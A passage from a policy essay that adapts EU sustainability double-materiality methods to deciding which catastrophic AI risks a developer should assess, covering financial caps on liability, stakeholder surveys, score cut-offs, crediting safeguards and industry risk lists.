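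| Harm if it happens | Expected harm | Most the company can expect to lose |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $0.25 billion | $0.25 billion |
| $100 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| $1 trillion | $5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| $5 trillion | $25 billion | $0.5 billion |

The financial score stops rising once the loss exceeds $100 billion, so an accident that would just bankrupt the developer gets the same score as one that would ruin several countries.

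If the developer were worth $2 trillion, its maximum expected loss would rise to $10 billion, which is still less than half of the expected harm. As a share of the company's value, the loss would be 0.5% in both cases. For any harm larger than the company, this share equals the probability of the harm. Investors judge losses relative to the company's value, so the financial test ranks such catastrophes only by likelihood. The human rights rule in the impact test gives severity priority over likelihood.

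Reasonable investors would disagree about whether a 0.5% chance of ruin is important. Some would want to know about any realistic way to lose their whole investment. Others would point out that technology shares often move by more than 0.5% in a day. A company that set its cut-off at an expected loss of 1% of its value would exclude this risk, along with every other catastrophe less likely than 1%.

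The cap matters less at high probabilities. If investors thought a developer had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe that would destroy it, their expected loss would be a tenth of the developer's value, which almost all of them would consider material. Amodei's estimate concerns AI in general, so it does not translate directly into a figure for Anthropic. The test is least reliable for improbable catastrophes, for which there is also the least evidence to prompt an investigation.

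Economists call a defendant who cannot pay for the harm it causes "judgment-proof". In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Steven Shavell found that such defendants have too little reason to take care, too much reason to engage in risky activities and less reason to buy liability insurance. In the example, a $1 billion safety programme that halved the probability of disaster would prevent $12.5 billion in expected harm but save the developer at most $0.25 billion. A developer that considered only its own finances would therefore not pay for it.

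Even these figures probably make the financial test look better than it is, because they assume that the company pays for harm up to the limit of its assets. Victims would have to prove that the model caused their losses, which could be difficult if an attacker had combined its advice with information from other sources. Many victims might live in countries where they could not easily sue. If the catastrophe killed everyone, nobody could bring a claim.

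### Making the developer pay for more of the harm

Defenders of a purely financial test can reply that governments and courts can turn harm into cost, and sometimes they do. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. Semafor reports that some of the money would come from the company's own funds, and *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) confirms that insurance did not fully cover the settlement. Liability worked here because the authors were identifiable and the company could afford to pay them.

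After a $5 trillion catastrophe, both lawsuits and fines would be limited by the same cap as before. Allmendinger and colleagues list penalties that include British fines on online services of up to 10% of worldwide revenue, which would be a tiny fraction of the harm.

Penalties imposed before any catastrophe are more promising, because the company still has the money to pay. If a developer that skipped required safety tests had a 50% chance of getting caught and would then pay $3 billion, its expected cost would be $1.5 billion, three times what the catastrophe contributes in the example. The AI Act's fines can work this way, since the Commission can impose them without waiting for a disaster. Courts could also penalize developers early. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed awarding punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have become uninsurable catastrophes,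 so that developers pay in advance for harm they could not cover later.

Under such rules the financial test gives better answers, but mostly because a developer would give high scores to risks that regulators and courts already penalise developers for ignoring. Risks that no authority had thought of would still score low, and those are the risks where a scoping method can help most.

Insurance could fill part of the gap. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, uses the example of house fires. A fire-resistant house also protects its neighbours, but the owner gains nothing from that protection and so spends too little on fire resistance. An insurer that covers the whole neighbourhood captures much more of the benefit, so it has a reason to demand better construction. Similarly, an insurer that had to pay for most of the damage from AI accidents might require developers to test for them.

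Insurers are moving away from this role. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that US state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. Semafor sees a possible parallel with cyber insurance, where insurers suffered large losses in the 2010s and then adapted with higher premiums, narrower cover and better data. However, insurers could learn from the many claims that cyberattacks produced, and catastrophes will be too rare to provide similar data. Even an insurer willing to cover them only raises the cap, because it can go bankrupt too.

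Another reply is that pension funds and index funds often own small stakes in almost every listed company, so they would share in the damage an AI catastrophe did to the rest of the economy. If other listed companies would bear $2 trillion of the $5 trillion in harm, their shareholders' expected loss is $10 billion, 20 times the expected loss on the developer's own shares. Investors who own the whole market would therefore have a strong financial reason to want the developer to test for the risk, even if someone who held only the developer's shares did not.

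This is a good argument about investors' interests, but it does not fit the tests as they stand. Paragraph 47 of ESRS 1 concerns effects on the company's own finances, and American filings disclose risks to an investment in the company itself. Losses elsewhere in a fund's portfolio would matter only indirectly, for instance if enough funds refused to buy the developer's shares and so raised its cost of capital. Funds may also have little power to make a developer count those losses. Anthropic's founders control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, so outside investors cannot outvote them on those matters. And many deaths and other harms would not affect share prices, so even a fund that owned a share of every listed company would have no financial stake in them.

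### What the financial test adds

Under double materiality, the financial test can add topics to the list but can't remove them. A catastrophic risk that passes the impact test therefore stays on the list, however little it could cost the developer. But if a badly designed formula makes the impact test miss a catastrophic risk, the financial test is unlikely to add it, because that test is weak on catastrophes.

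Scoring financial loss adds topics that are mostly business problems. Ortutay reports that Anthropic warned of a shortage of computing power and of its dependence on a few large customers, including SpaceX and Microsoft. Nolan also mentions the company's legal dispute with the Pentagon. Any of these could seriously damage the company, but a safety team could not learn much about them by testing a model. A developer should send them to its finance or legal staff and keep its biologists and security researchers for risks to people and the environment.

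An accident at a rival is more useful for deciding what to assess. The impact test would not normally cover it, because the developer has no connection with the harm, but Anthropic evidently considers it a risk to its own business. The developer can check whether its own model has the same weakness, even though it cannot test the rival's.

Financial information can also reveal mistakes in the impact scores. If families sue over a chatbot's advice, or insurers refuse to cover a particular use, the harm may be worse or more common than the developer assumed, and the developer should score it again. A lack of lawsuits is weaker evidence of safety, since Allmendinger and colleagues' results suggest that people who suffer diffuse harms can rarely make the company pay.

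The method depends on keeping the two scores separate. Suppose a developer gave an engineered pathogen 5 for harm and 1 for financial loss, and gave a delayed data centre 3 and 4. With a cut-off of 4 on either test, both risks would stay on the list. If the developer averaged the scores, the data centre would rank above the pathogen, with 3.5 against 3, and neither would reach the cut-off. Managers could repeat the mistake later by using the financial scores to divide up the testing budget.

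The financial test can push a developer towards greater harm. Falling behind competitors is a serious financial risk, and the obvious response is to release more capable models sooner. Mills describes this tension in Anthropic's filing, where the company acknowledges that its success depends on having the best models and that their capabilities may advance faster than its safety measures. Under paragraph 51 of ESRS 1, if a company's response to one risk creates a material harm or risk elsewhere, the company has to make the connection clear in its reporting. In scoping, a developer that brought forward a release for commercial reasons should treat the new date as a reason to reassess the model's risks, especially if the change left less time for testing.

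## Asking the people affected

A developer's own staff could do all the scoring described so far, but they may not know how a harm affects the people who suffer it, or even that it is happening. A materiality assessment therefore also includes the views of affected stakeholders. For a catastrophic AI risk, nearly everyone is an affected stakeholder. A developer cannot ask them all, and its choice of whom to ask could change which risks it assesses.

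### Evidence about harm, not a vote

Under paragraph 42 of EFRAG's ESRS 1, the results of talking to affected stakeholders are "a key input" to the impact test. The company still makes the judgement, using severity and likelihood. If nurses report that a chatbot often gets drug doses wrong, the developer learns how common and serious the errors are, but it would learn almost nothing about engineered pathogens from hearing that the same nurses aren't worried about them.

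According to ADEC ESG's *GRI Standards Revisions Part 3*, GRI's earlier definition of materiality took account of both the company's impacts and stakeholders' assessments and decisions, but the 2021 revision largely removed the latter. GRI (2021) makes the significance of an impact "the sole criterion" for whether a topic is material. Companies should still consult people to find impacts and judge their significance, but a topic is no longer material just because people care about it.

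The typical affected stakeholders in the ESRS are workers, communities, and consumers and end-users, with particular attention to vulnerable people in each group. For an AI developer, these would include contractors who label training data, people who live near its data centres and teenagers who use its chatbot. Companies may also treat nature as a "silent" stakeholder by relying on scientific data or environmental groups. GRI's guidance goes further by including people who cannot express their views, such as future generations.

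The ESRS do not require a separate consultation for the materiality assessment. A company that already talks to affected people as part of its due diligence can reuse the results, and it may also ask them directly. Unions, non-governmental organisations and other civil society groups can act as proxies. The firmest duty is to workers' representatives. Management must inform them and discuss with them the relevant information and how to obtain and verify it. At an AI developer, safety researchers who have representatives could use this process to point out a missing risk.

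Under GRI's more demanding guidance, companies should consult people directly where they can, allow for language barriers and imbalances of power, protect participants from reprisals, and give priority to those who could suffer the worst harm. But GRI requires companies only to specify which stakeholders and experts informed the process. They do not have to publish what those people said or whether it changed anything.

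### How consultation can go wrong

People already attending an event are the easiest to survey, but their views may not be representative. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event on how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median answer before the event was about 50%. In a 2023 survey of 1,321 AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question was 5%. The wording differed slightly and AI had advanced between the surveys, but much of the gap probably arose because the audience had chosen to attend.

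The people a developer can most easily survey might be biased in the opposite direction. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) found that 60% of AI experts at universities had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of AI experts at private companies.

Investors can also outweigh the people affected if a company averages everyone's answers. Suppose a developer asks 80 investors and 20 call-centre workers to score the harm from job losses. The investors each give it 2 out of 5 and the workers each give it 5. The average is 2.6, below a cut-off of 3, even though all the workers who might lose their jobs gave it the highest score. Investors' opinions are useful for the financial test, but they should not lower the score for harm to other people.

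Both standards let companies ask for feedback on a list they have already drawn up. This is a sensible final check, but if it is the only consultation, people may never see the risks the company has already removed. GRI suggests that companies publish a chart of the initial list with the cut-off marked on it, and a developer could show participants a similar chart before it decides.

Consultation can change a developer's decisions. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide about how its models should behave. Most of their views agreed with the Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models, and OpenAI changed the rules in response to some of the disagreements. However, the survey did not cover which risks to assess.

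### Experts and the public rank AI risks differently

Whether the choice of respondents would change a developer's list is partly an empirical question, and recent surveys help to answer it.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about the 24 types of risk in the MIT AI Risk Repository. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk within their expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how much harm they expected over the next five years. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

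Anthropic surveyed a nationally representative sample of 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025. The survey was the company's first to reach people who do not use AI. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs* reports the main results.

| Respondents | Question | Three highest answers |
|---|---|---|
| Experts (Saeri and colleagues) | How severe is the harm likely to be, from 1 to 5? | Dangerous capabilities, races between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks (3.49 each) |
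| The same experts | Which three risks concern you most? | Weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), concentration of power (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%) |
| US public (The Decoder) | What worries you about AI? | Job loss (64%), losing the ability to think for oneself (56%), misinformation (52%) |

If a developer could assess only three risks, the public's list would include none of the three that experts rank as most severe. Only one risk on it, false or misleading content, would also be among the experts' main concerns.

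The answers depend on what is asked as well as who is asked. The public's second-highest worry is close to the risk type "overreliance and unsafe use", which the experts ranked 20th by severity but eighth among their main concerns. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the severity scale may have missed part of what worried people. The two rankings also come from different groups of experts, because experts scored severity only for risks they knew about but could all choose any risk as a main concern.

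A longer list of risks would reduce the disagreement. The experts gave inequality and unemployment, the public's main worry, an 11% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 even if governments and companies took pragmatic, cost-effective measures. Only five risks exceeded 10% in that scenario, so an expert panel could include the public's main worry on a fairly short list. All 24 risks had at least a 5% chance. The choice of respondents therefore matters most when a developer can include only a few risks.

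The experts' average scores should not decide close cases, because risks with similar averages can differ in their chance of catastrophic harm. False information scored 3.44, almost the same as dangerous capabilities, but its chance of catastrophic harm without new measures was 12.8%, compared with 21.5% for dangerous capabilities.

McClain and colleagues asked 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts the same questions in 2024, which allows a more direct comparison. Among the public, 56% were extremely or very concerned about job loss, compared with 25% of the experts. For loss of human connection, the figures were 57% and 37%. The groups were close on inaccurate information (66% of the public and 70% of the experts), and 55% of each group were this concerned about bias. If a developer kept every topic that at least half of respondents were this concerned about, it would keep all four after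 asking the public, but only inaccurate information and bias after asking the experts.

These experts had written papers for AI conferences or presented at them, and did not necessarily specialise in risk. The public has also grown more worried about job loss, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

American answers may not represent the rest of the world. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, cites 2023 research in which cybersecurity was the top concern globally, ahead of manipulation, privacy and job loss. A global panel might therefore rank one of the Code's four specified risks first, although many people who worry about cybersecurity may be thinking of their own bank accounts rather than power grids.

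### What people mean by risk

A German study suggests that the public cares more about catastrophes than these surveys might imply. For *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany, about 71 things AI might do within ten years. The table shows ratings for four of them, on scales from −100 (very unlikely or low risk) to +100 (very likely or high risk).

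| In ten years, AI... | Likelihood: experts | Likelihood: public | Personal risk: experts | Personal risk: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | 31 | 42 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | 18 | 44 | 57 |
| destroys many jobs | 57 | 46 | 46 | 49 |
| knows everything about me | 35 | 44 | 74 | 61 |

The public considered loss of control and extinction much more likely than the experts did, so a public panel would not necessarily drop these risks if the developer asked about them. The experts considered job losses more likely than the public did.

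In the last two columns, both groups saw less personal risk in AI destroying humanity than in AI knowing everything about them. This would be odd if they were rating severity alone. They probably also considered how unlikely extinction seemed, since the question asked about "risk" and did not tell them to assume that the event would happen. A developer that used such answers as severity scores and then combined them with likelihood would count likelihood twice. It should ask separately how bad an event would be if it happened and how likely it is.

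Participants also answered quickly. Each rated 15 scenarios on five questions, and the median member of the public finished the survey in 9.8 minutes, less than eight seconds per rating. Brauner and colleagues accept that they captured emotional reactions more than careful thought. Only about 25 experts would have rated each scenario, so small differences in the expert columns mean little.

### Four substitutes for asking everyone

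GRI's guidance allows companies to consult credible representatives when they cannot consult widely about collective harms such as corruption or greenhouse gas emissions. An engineered pandemic raises the same problem. A developer has at least four substitutes for wide consultation, each suited to different questions.

**Expert elicitation** is the best way to judge whether a model could plausibly cause a catastrophe, because most people cannot tell which steps in a biological attack are difficult. Its main weakness is that the result depends on which experts are asked. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, 79% of the experts came from Europe or North America, and some had nominated themselves. The researchers also caution that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Expertise in AI is not enough either, because *Why do Experts Disagree on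 Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts have had limited exposure to the central ideas of AI safety.

A mixed panel reduces the problem. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 76 experts in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, weapons and discrimination about ways to reduce risk. Only 7.9% worked in industry, which the researchers consider a limitation. When choosing which risks to assess, a low share would help because few panellists would have a commercial interest in a short list of risks, but the panel would still need someone who knew what the developer's unreleased models could do.

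**Representative public panels** are better for questions of value, such as whether it would be a severe harm if most people stopped thinking for themselves. They also include people who never use AI but could still be harmed by it. A panel that met for several days could avoid the eight-second problem by borrowing from the Delphi method, in which members read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. An independent organisation should run it, since The Decoder reports that only 15% of Americans trust AI companies to make the right decisions about AI, while Leodex's *Anthropic Survey* puts the figure for independent experts at 43%.

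**Civil society groups** can follow a technical subject for months and challenge a developer in detail. They did this over fundamental rights during the drafting of the Code, with some success. But each group has its own priorities, so a union will probably raise job losses and a digital rights group will raise privacy, while no group may raise pathogens. A developer could also invite only friendly groups, so it should publish which groups it invited and which declined.

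**Independent scientific panels** differ from expert elicitation because the developer does not choose the members. The AI Act provides for one, which can alert the AI Office if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level. A panel like this could give every developer the same starting list of risks, making it easier to compare what each one leaves out. But it would know less about any particular model than the developer does, and the developer might release its next model before the panel reacts.

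A scientific panel could reasonably supply the starting list, and experts could judge pathways to harm and their likelihood. Public panels and civil society groups would judge the severity of social harms and suggest missing risks. Any of them should be able to add a risk, but a lack of concern should not be enough to remove one. Otherwise the pathogen could drop off the list because survey respondents were focused on their jobs.

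### People who do not exist yet

Future people are harder to represent than the present public because nobody can ask them whether a proxy got their interests right. But including them could change the ranking.

Suppose one risk is a pandemic that kills ten million people and another is an AI-enabled dictatorship that kills the same number and then lasts for centuries. The two look equal in present-day deaths, but the dictatorship would also harm many future generations, who have no say today. A survey of living people might capture some of that later harm, since many care about their descendants, but it would not show how much weight future people would want their interests to have.

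A developer could appoint someone to argue for future people during scoping, much as environmental groups argue for nature. But that person would have no mandate from future people and could justify almost any priority by imagining enough future lives. A safer approach is to score each risk with and without its effects on later generations. If a risk makes the list either way, the developer does not have to decide how much those effects should count. If it makes the list only because of those effects, the developer should write down how it expects the harm to last that long, so that others can dispute the explanation.

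### What a developer cannot tell them

People consulted about a risk need to know what they are judging, but a detailed account of how a model could help with a biological attack might also help an attacker. Barrett and colleagues recommend publishing much of the risk documentation while leaving out details such as security vulnerabilities, especially if auditors or other suitable bodies can see what was left out.

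Secrecy limits public consultation on some questions much more than others. A public panel can judge how bad ten million deaths would be without learning which pathogen the developer has in mind or which step the model makes easier. Only the people estimating likelihood need that information, and a small group of vetted experts could examine it under security controls.

Secrecy can also hide a weak argument. If a developer decides not to assess a biological risk and keeps all its reasons confidential, the public cannot tell whether it had good evidence or simply wanted to avoid the tests. The developer could at least publish the general type of risk, its decision, the kind of evidence it used, and whether any of the vetted experts disagreed, since none of this would tell an attacker how to make a pathogen.

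## Setting the cut-off and giving credit for safeguards

Once a developer has scored its risks, it still has to decide how high a score must be for a risk to be assessed, and how far its existing safeguards should lower the score. The ESRS leave the cut-off almost entirely to the company. They have a rule on safeguards, but it becomes circular for a new AI model, because a developer learns whether its safeguards work largely by assessing the risk.

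### Where companies draw the line

Paragraph 37 of EFRAG's ESRS 1 calls for "appropriate qualitative considerations and quantitative thresholds" but gives no numbers. EFRAG's *IG1*, the guide to the earlier standards, says a company can set the cut-off for financial risks as an amount of money or a percentage of its revenue or assets. Harm to people has no such unit, so the cut-off is usually a score.

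Suppose a developer gives 2.8 out of 5 to the risk that people rely too heavily on its chatbot. It would have to assess that risk with a cut-off of 2, but not with the cut-off of 3 that STRABAG and adidas use. Some companies may accept their software's default cut-off. Greenly's *How are thresholds for financial and materiality impact computed*, a help page from a software company, explains that its tool converts scores to a scale of 100 and treats anything above 50 as material unless the user changes the setting. Whether the chatbot risk passes that default depends on the conversion. A score of 2.8 becomes 56 if 0 on the old scale is 0 on the new one, but 45 if the lowest possible score of 1 becomes 0.

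*Materiality matters (!)* (2025), a study by the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, examined the first ESRS reports of 91 listed companies. About 80% gave some explanation of their cut-offs, while 17 gave none. Many defined the cut-off for harm as a score, such as 2 out of 5. Some only repeated the scoring steps in EFRAG's guidance, without explaining how they had applied them to their own business. A better practice was to define each level, so that readers could dispute the level a company chose. For the scope of an environmental harm, "low" could mean that it occurred in one location, "medium" in a few, "high" that it was widespread and "very high" that it occurred everywhere the company operated.

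Companies explained their exclusions less well. For environmental and governance topics they judged immaterial, only 54% gave enough information about how they reached that conclusion, and more than 27% gave none. ESMA's sample was not representative, and these were first attempts, but explanations did not clearly become more detailed in the second year. The accounting firm EY (2026) compared two years of reports from 196 companies and found that 23% described their assessment only briefly, up five percentage points from the year before.

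Luxembourg's financial regulator found that almost half of the companies it reviewed reported topics beyond those in the ESRS, often with doubtful justification, and suggested stricter cut-offs and better documentation (CSSF, 2025). Better documentation would help with AI risks too, but stricter cut-offs could exclude risks such as loss of control, which would also be topics beyond those in the ESRS.

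A developer that sets its cut-off after scoring can see which risks each possible cut-off would exclude. If a weapons risk scored 3.1 and testing for it would delay a release, managers might be tempted to look for reasons to set the cut-off at 3.2. Fixing the cut-off before scoring removes most of this temptation, although an assessor who knows the cut-off can still adjust a score to fall above or below it.

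A shortage of staff creates a similar temptation. If twelve risks pass and the developer has enough specialists to assess only eight, it could raise the cut-off until eight remain. Its records would then show four serious risks as immaterial. It would be more honest to keep all twelve on the list and record that four have not yet been assessed, so that others can ask whether the developer should release the model before assessing them.

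### What 241 companies decided

The best evidence on the results of this discretion comes from Nahrstedt's 2026 working paper, *Double Materiality in Practice*. Nahrstedt drew a random sample of 350 listed EU companies with more than 500 employees, balanced by sector and market value, and kept the 241 whose reports for 2024 followed the ESRS. For each of the ten ESRS topics, Nahrstedt recorded whether the company had found a material harm, benefit, financial risk or financial opportunity. One such finding was enough to make the topic material. By the end of April 2026, 202 of the companies had published a comparable second report.

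The table gives the results for nine topics, with EY's second-year figures for comparison. It omits pollution, which had the largest fall in Nahrstedt's sample, at 4.5 percentage points.

| Topic | Nahrstedt's sample: share finding it material in 2024 | Nahrstedt's sample: change in 2025 (percentage points) | EY's sample: share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 99.6% | 0 | 99.5% |
| Own workforce | 99.6% | 0 | 100% |
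| Business conduct | 97.1% | +1.5 | 97.4% |
| Resource use | 79.7% | −1.5 | 72.4% |
| Workers in the value chain | 71.0% | 0 | 76.5% |
| Consumers and end-users | 70.5% | −0.5 | 68.9% |
| Biodiversity | 42.5% | −1.0 | 52.0% |
| Water | 42.3% | −2.0 | 38.3% |
| Affected communities | 37.9% | +0.5 | 39.3% |

A company's choice of cut-off hardly matters for the first three topics, because almost any reasonable cut-off would include them. It matters much more for topics further down the table. The bottom topic, affected communities, is where a developer would most naturally put an engineered pathogen or government surveillance.

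Only five of 23 information technology companies (21.7%) found that topic material, and Nahrstedt treats results for such small groups as indicative only. Under the method the paper uses for its margins of error, this result is compatible with a true rate from about 10% to 42%, a range that includes the rate for the whole sample.

A low rate does not show that these companies made a mistake, either. Nine of the 11 utilities found affected communities material, probably because they build power lines and plants near people's homes, which most software companies do not. But an AI developer that used its sector as a guide would find that nearly four in five technology companies had left out the topic, and it might do the same without considering how its own products differ.

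### Three explanations for a small decline

In the second year, the average company counted 0.7% fewer topics as material. Across the 202 companies, that is a net loss of about 15 topics out of 2,020 decisions. Most of the change was in financial risks and opportunities, while findings of harm were stable on average.

About ten companies added affected communities as a topic and about nine dropped it, so the total barely changed even though roughly one company in eleven had reversed its decision.

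Nahrstedt offers three explanations for the decline. Companies may have learned to make more careful assessments, copied others in their sector, or narrowed their reports because they expected the EU to relax the rules. The data do not show which explanation is correct, and more than one could be true.

In AI, a developer's reason for dropping a risk would matter a great deal. A developer that dropped a risk after learning more about it would have improved its list. If it dropped the risk because its competitors had, the whole industry could end up overlooking the same risk. If it dropped the risk because it expected weaker regulation, its list would reflect political expectations even though the danger to the public hadn't changed.

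Publishing scores and cut-offs would help to tell these cases apart. If a risk fell from 3.2 to 2.8 while the cut-off stayed at 3, the developer should be able to point to new evidence about the risk. If the score stayed at 3.2 and the cut-off rose to 3.5, the developer would have to justify the new cut-off. Nahrstedt could record only whether each topic counted, so we can't tell from the study whether the scores or the cut-offs had changed.

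Counting entries would not settle the matter, because a company can shorten its list by merging them. EY found that the number of separate impacts, risks and opportunities in its sample fell by 8.4%, from 7,872 to 7,209, and the companies usually explained that they had merged similar items. An AI developer could likewise combine cyberattacks and biological weapons into "misuse" without judging either to be less serious.

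### When a safeguard lowers the score

Even with a fixed cut-off, a company can change the result by giving its own safeguards more or less credit. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens makes misuse less likely, and a system that shuts down a malfunctioning AI agent limits the damage. The company can score a harm as if these measures did not exist (what accountants call a gross score) or include their effect (a net score).

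In its earlier guidance, EFRAG favoured gross scores for environmental harm and had companies report their safeguards separately. It left detailed guidance on social harms for later. ESMA could confirm that 72.5% of the companies in its sample had used gross scores. Most of the others did not make their method clear, and a few said they had adjusted their scores for safeguards. Nahrstedt suspects that some companies also recorded their safeguards as benefits, which the standards do not allow.

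Paragraph 43 of the revised EFRAG standard sets different rules for actual and potential harm. A company scores actual harm as it occurred. After an oil spill, containing the oil lowers the score, but repairing the damage later in the same year does not. Similarly, if a chatbot exposed the private conversations of 10,000 users before engineers stopped the leak, the developer would score the harm to those 10,000 people, even if a million had been at risk. Paying them compensation that year would not lower the score.

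For potential harm, safeguards count only if the company has already implemented them and they "can reasonably be assumed to effectively reduce the severity or likelihood" of that harm. Planned measures and policies that depend on future action to work do not count, so a developer would get no credit for promising to add a filter before release.

The same paragraph makes a partial exception. The assessment must take into account that readers may find information about a harm useful however well the company manages it. EFRAG (2025) explains that its technical experts had recommended that companies score some topics "without considering the policies and actions" in place. EFRAG's board extended the idea to individual impacts as well as whole topics, but made the language less prescriptive. The resulting wording does not identify any harm that a company must always score without counting its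 safeguards.

The rule was contentious during drafting. ERT (2025), which represents large European companies, objected that judging the expected effectiveness of safeguards is subjective and could be legally sensitive. Its response also reproduces a note on a disagreement within EFRAG. Some members thought a topic should not be left out just because a sector already had high standards of prevention, while others opposed gross scoring.

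*Navigating the revised ESRS* (Forvis Mazars, 2026) explains that companies already reporting can choose between the old and revised standards for 2026. Two companies with the same hazard and safeguards could therefore reach different conclusions that year and both comply.

### Why the rule is circular for AI

A reporting rule can rely on what a company already knows about its safeguards. A factory with a wastewater filter can measure the water that comes out, and it does so whether or not it reports on pollution. An AI developer gets much of its evidence about safeguards from the risk assessment itself, in which specialists try to get round them. If it used the rule for scoping, it could go wrong in four steps:

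1. The developer judges that its new model could help someone make a pathogen. Without safeguards, the risk is above the cut-off.
2. It has a filter for dangerous requests, which worked on the previous model. It assumes that the filter will work again and lowers the likelihood.
3. The risk falls below the cut-off, so the developer does not assess it in depth.
4. Nobody tests the filter against the new model, and the assumption in the second step goes unchecked.

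The filter might well work, but the new model could understand coded or indirect requests that the old one could not, and answer some that the filter misses. Without the tests it skipped, the developer would not find this out. It could then cite the lack of known failures as a reason to trust the filter on the next model too.

A strict reading of the rule would avoid part of the problem. A model's safeguards may not be operating before its release, so the developer could treat them as planned and give them no credit. But the developer could also argue that a filter already running on its other products counts as implemented, and the standard does not address this case. The words "reasonably be assumed" do not help much, because they do not specify whether a company needs test results, an expert's opinion or only a plausible explanation.

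The assumption is even weaker for a model that anyone can download, because users can remove its safeguards. A developer should give those safeguards little or no credit, even if they work perfectly on its own website.

### Scoring before or after safeguards

Net scores describe the danger people actually face, reward developers for investing in protection, and direct specialists towards risks that nobody has dealt with yet. If a developer ignored every safeguard when scoring risks, its list could become very long, and its biologists might spend weeks confirming what they had established a month earlier.

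Gross scores can also be hard to define. A developer could imagine its model without a filter, without training to refuse requests, or without the laws that deter criminals from misusing it, and each version would give a different score. A sensible approach is to leave out only the protections that the developer has added and that could fail. A text-only model's inability to produce fake photographs would still count, since it is a limit on what the model can do and no attacker can switch it off.

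The main weakness of net scores is that they hide how much depends on a safeguard. Suppose two risks both have a net score of 2 out of 5. Without any protection, the first would still score 2, but the second, which a filter keeps low, would score 5. If the filter failed, the second risk could become a catastrophe. A developer that saw only the net scores would give the two equal priority, although the second needs testing much more.

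The developer should therefore use the gross score to decide whether a risk gets a full assessment. The net score is more useful afterwards, when the developer has test results and must decide whether the model is safe enough to release. This avoids the circularity, because only a tested safeguard can lower a score.

The drawback is a longer list, but not every assessment has to start from scratch. If specialists recently tested the same safeguard on a very similar model, the developer could reuse their results and check only what had changed. It would still have to show that the models were similar in the ways that mattered, and a developer in a hurry might overstate the similarity. Keeping the risk on the list at least lets others question that judgement.

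### A list fixed by someone else

The company's own cut-off matters less if an outside body has already decided which topics count. For financial materiality, the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB), an American standard-setter, listed the topics likely to matter to investors in each industry. The revised ESRS make such industry guidance optional.

Some evidence suggests that such lists contain useful information. Nahrstedt cites a 2016 study by Khan, Serafeim and Yoon, which found that companies rated well on their industry's SASB topics outperformed those rated worse. Other research found that sustainability information was more relevant to share prices when it concerned SASB topics. An outside body can therefore identify topics that matter without examining every company.

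But these studies test whether the topics matter to investors, and a list that does well on them could still omit serious harm to other people. Share prices are also a poor test of whether a list includes the right catastrophes, since there are no losses to study from a catastrophe that has never happened.

Nahrstedt criticizes industry lists for hiding differences between companies in the same sector. The problem would be acute in AI, where one company might sell a tool that imitates voices and another an agent that writes and runs code. The obvious danger is fraud from the first and cyberattacks from the second, but an industry list could give them the same topics because both are software companies. A committee might also need years to add a danger that a developer discovered in its own tests last week.

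A company's own judgement is better suited to such cases because the company knows its product and can react quickly. But the company also pays for the tests and loses money if they delay a release, so it has a reason to want a short list of risks. A standard-setter has less reason to want one, and its list makes companies easier to compare.

Lists also influence what companies find. The earlier ESRS divided the topic of a company's own workforce into unusually detailed items, and ESMA found that nearly 80% of companies had identified at least one material issue at that level of detail. No ESRS topic specifically covers AI. About 26% of the sample reported an issue related to data, cybersecurity or the use of AI, but some presented it as a separate topic and others put similar issues under consumers or business conduct. A common list would make those reports easier to compare, but companies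 might not look for issues that aren't on it.

The EU has moved towards giving companies more discretion. According to EFRAG, they no longer have to consider the full list of ESRS topics. During the consultation, stakeholders asked for minimum criteria on when a company could judge a whole topic at once.

For AI, the two approaches work best together. An outside body could set a minimum list of severe risks, as the Code does with its four, and the developer would apply its own cut-off only to other risks. The developer could then add risks to the list but not remove any. The body would need to review the list regularly.

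An investor group's proposal could make it easier to check how developers use their discretion over risks outside the minimum list. In its *Amended ESRS Exposure Draft July 2025 Public Consultation Survey* (2025), Better Finance warns that the revised standards could give companies too much freedom, and recommends a checklist of topics with an "outlier flag". For AI, every developer could go through the same checklist and flag any risk that it left out but most others assess. A developer with a good reason could still exclude the risk. The flag would not reveal a risk that every developer had left out, so someone other than the developers would have to write the checklist.

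## What an auditor can check

A developer could follow every step of a materiality assessment and still leave out a serious risk. An outside auditor therefore needs to check whether the developer followed its procedure, whether the evidence supports the scores, and whether the final list of risks is right.

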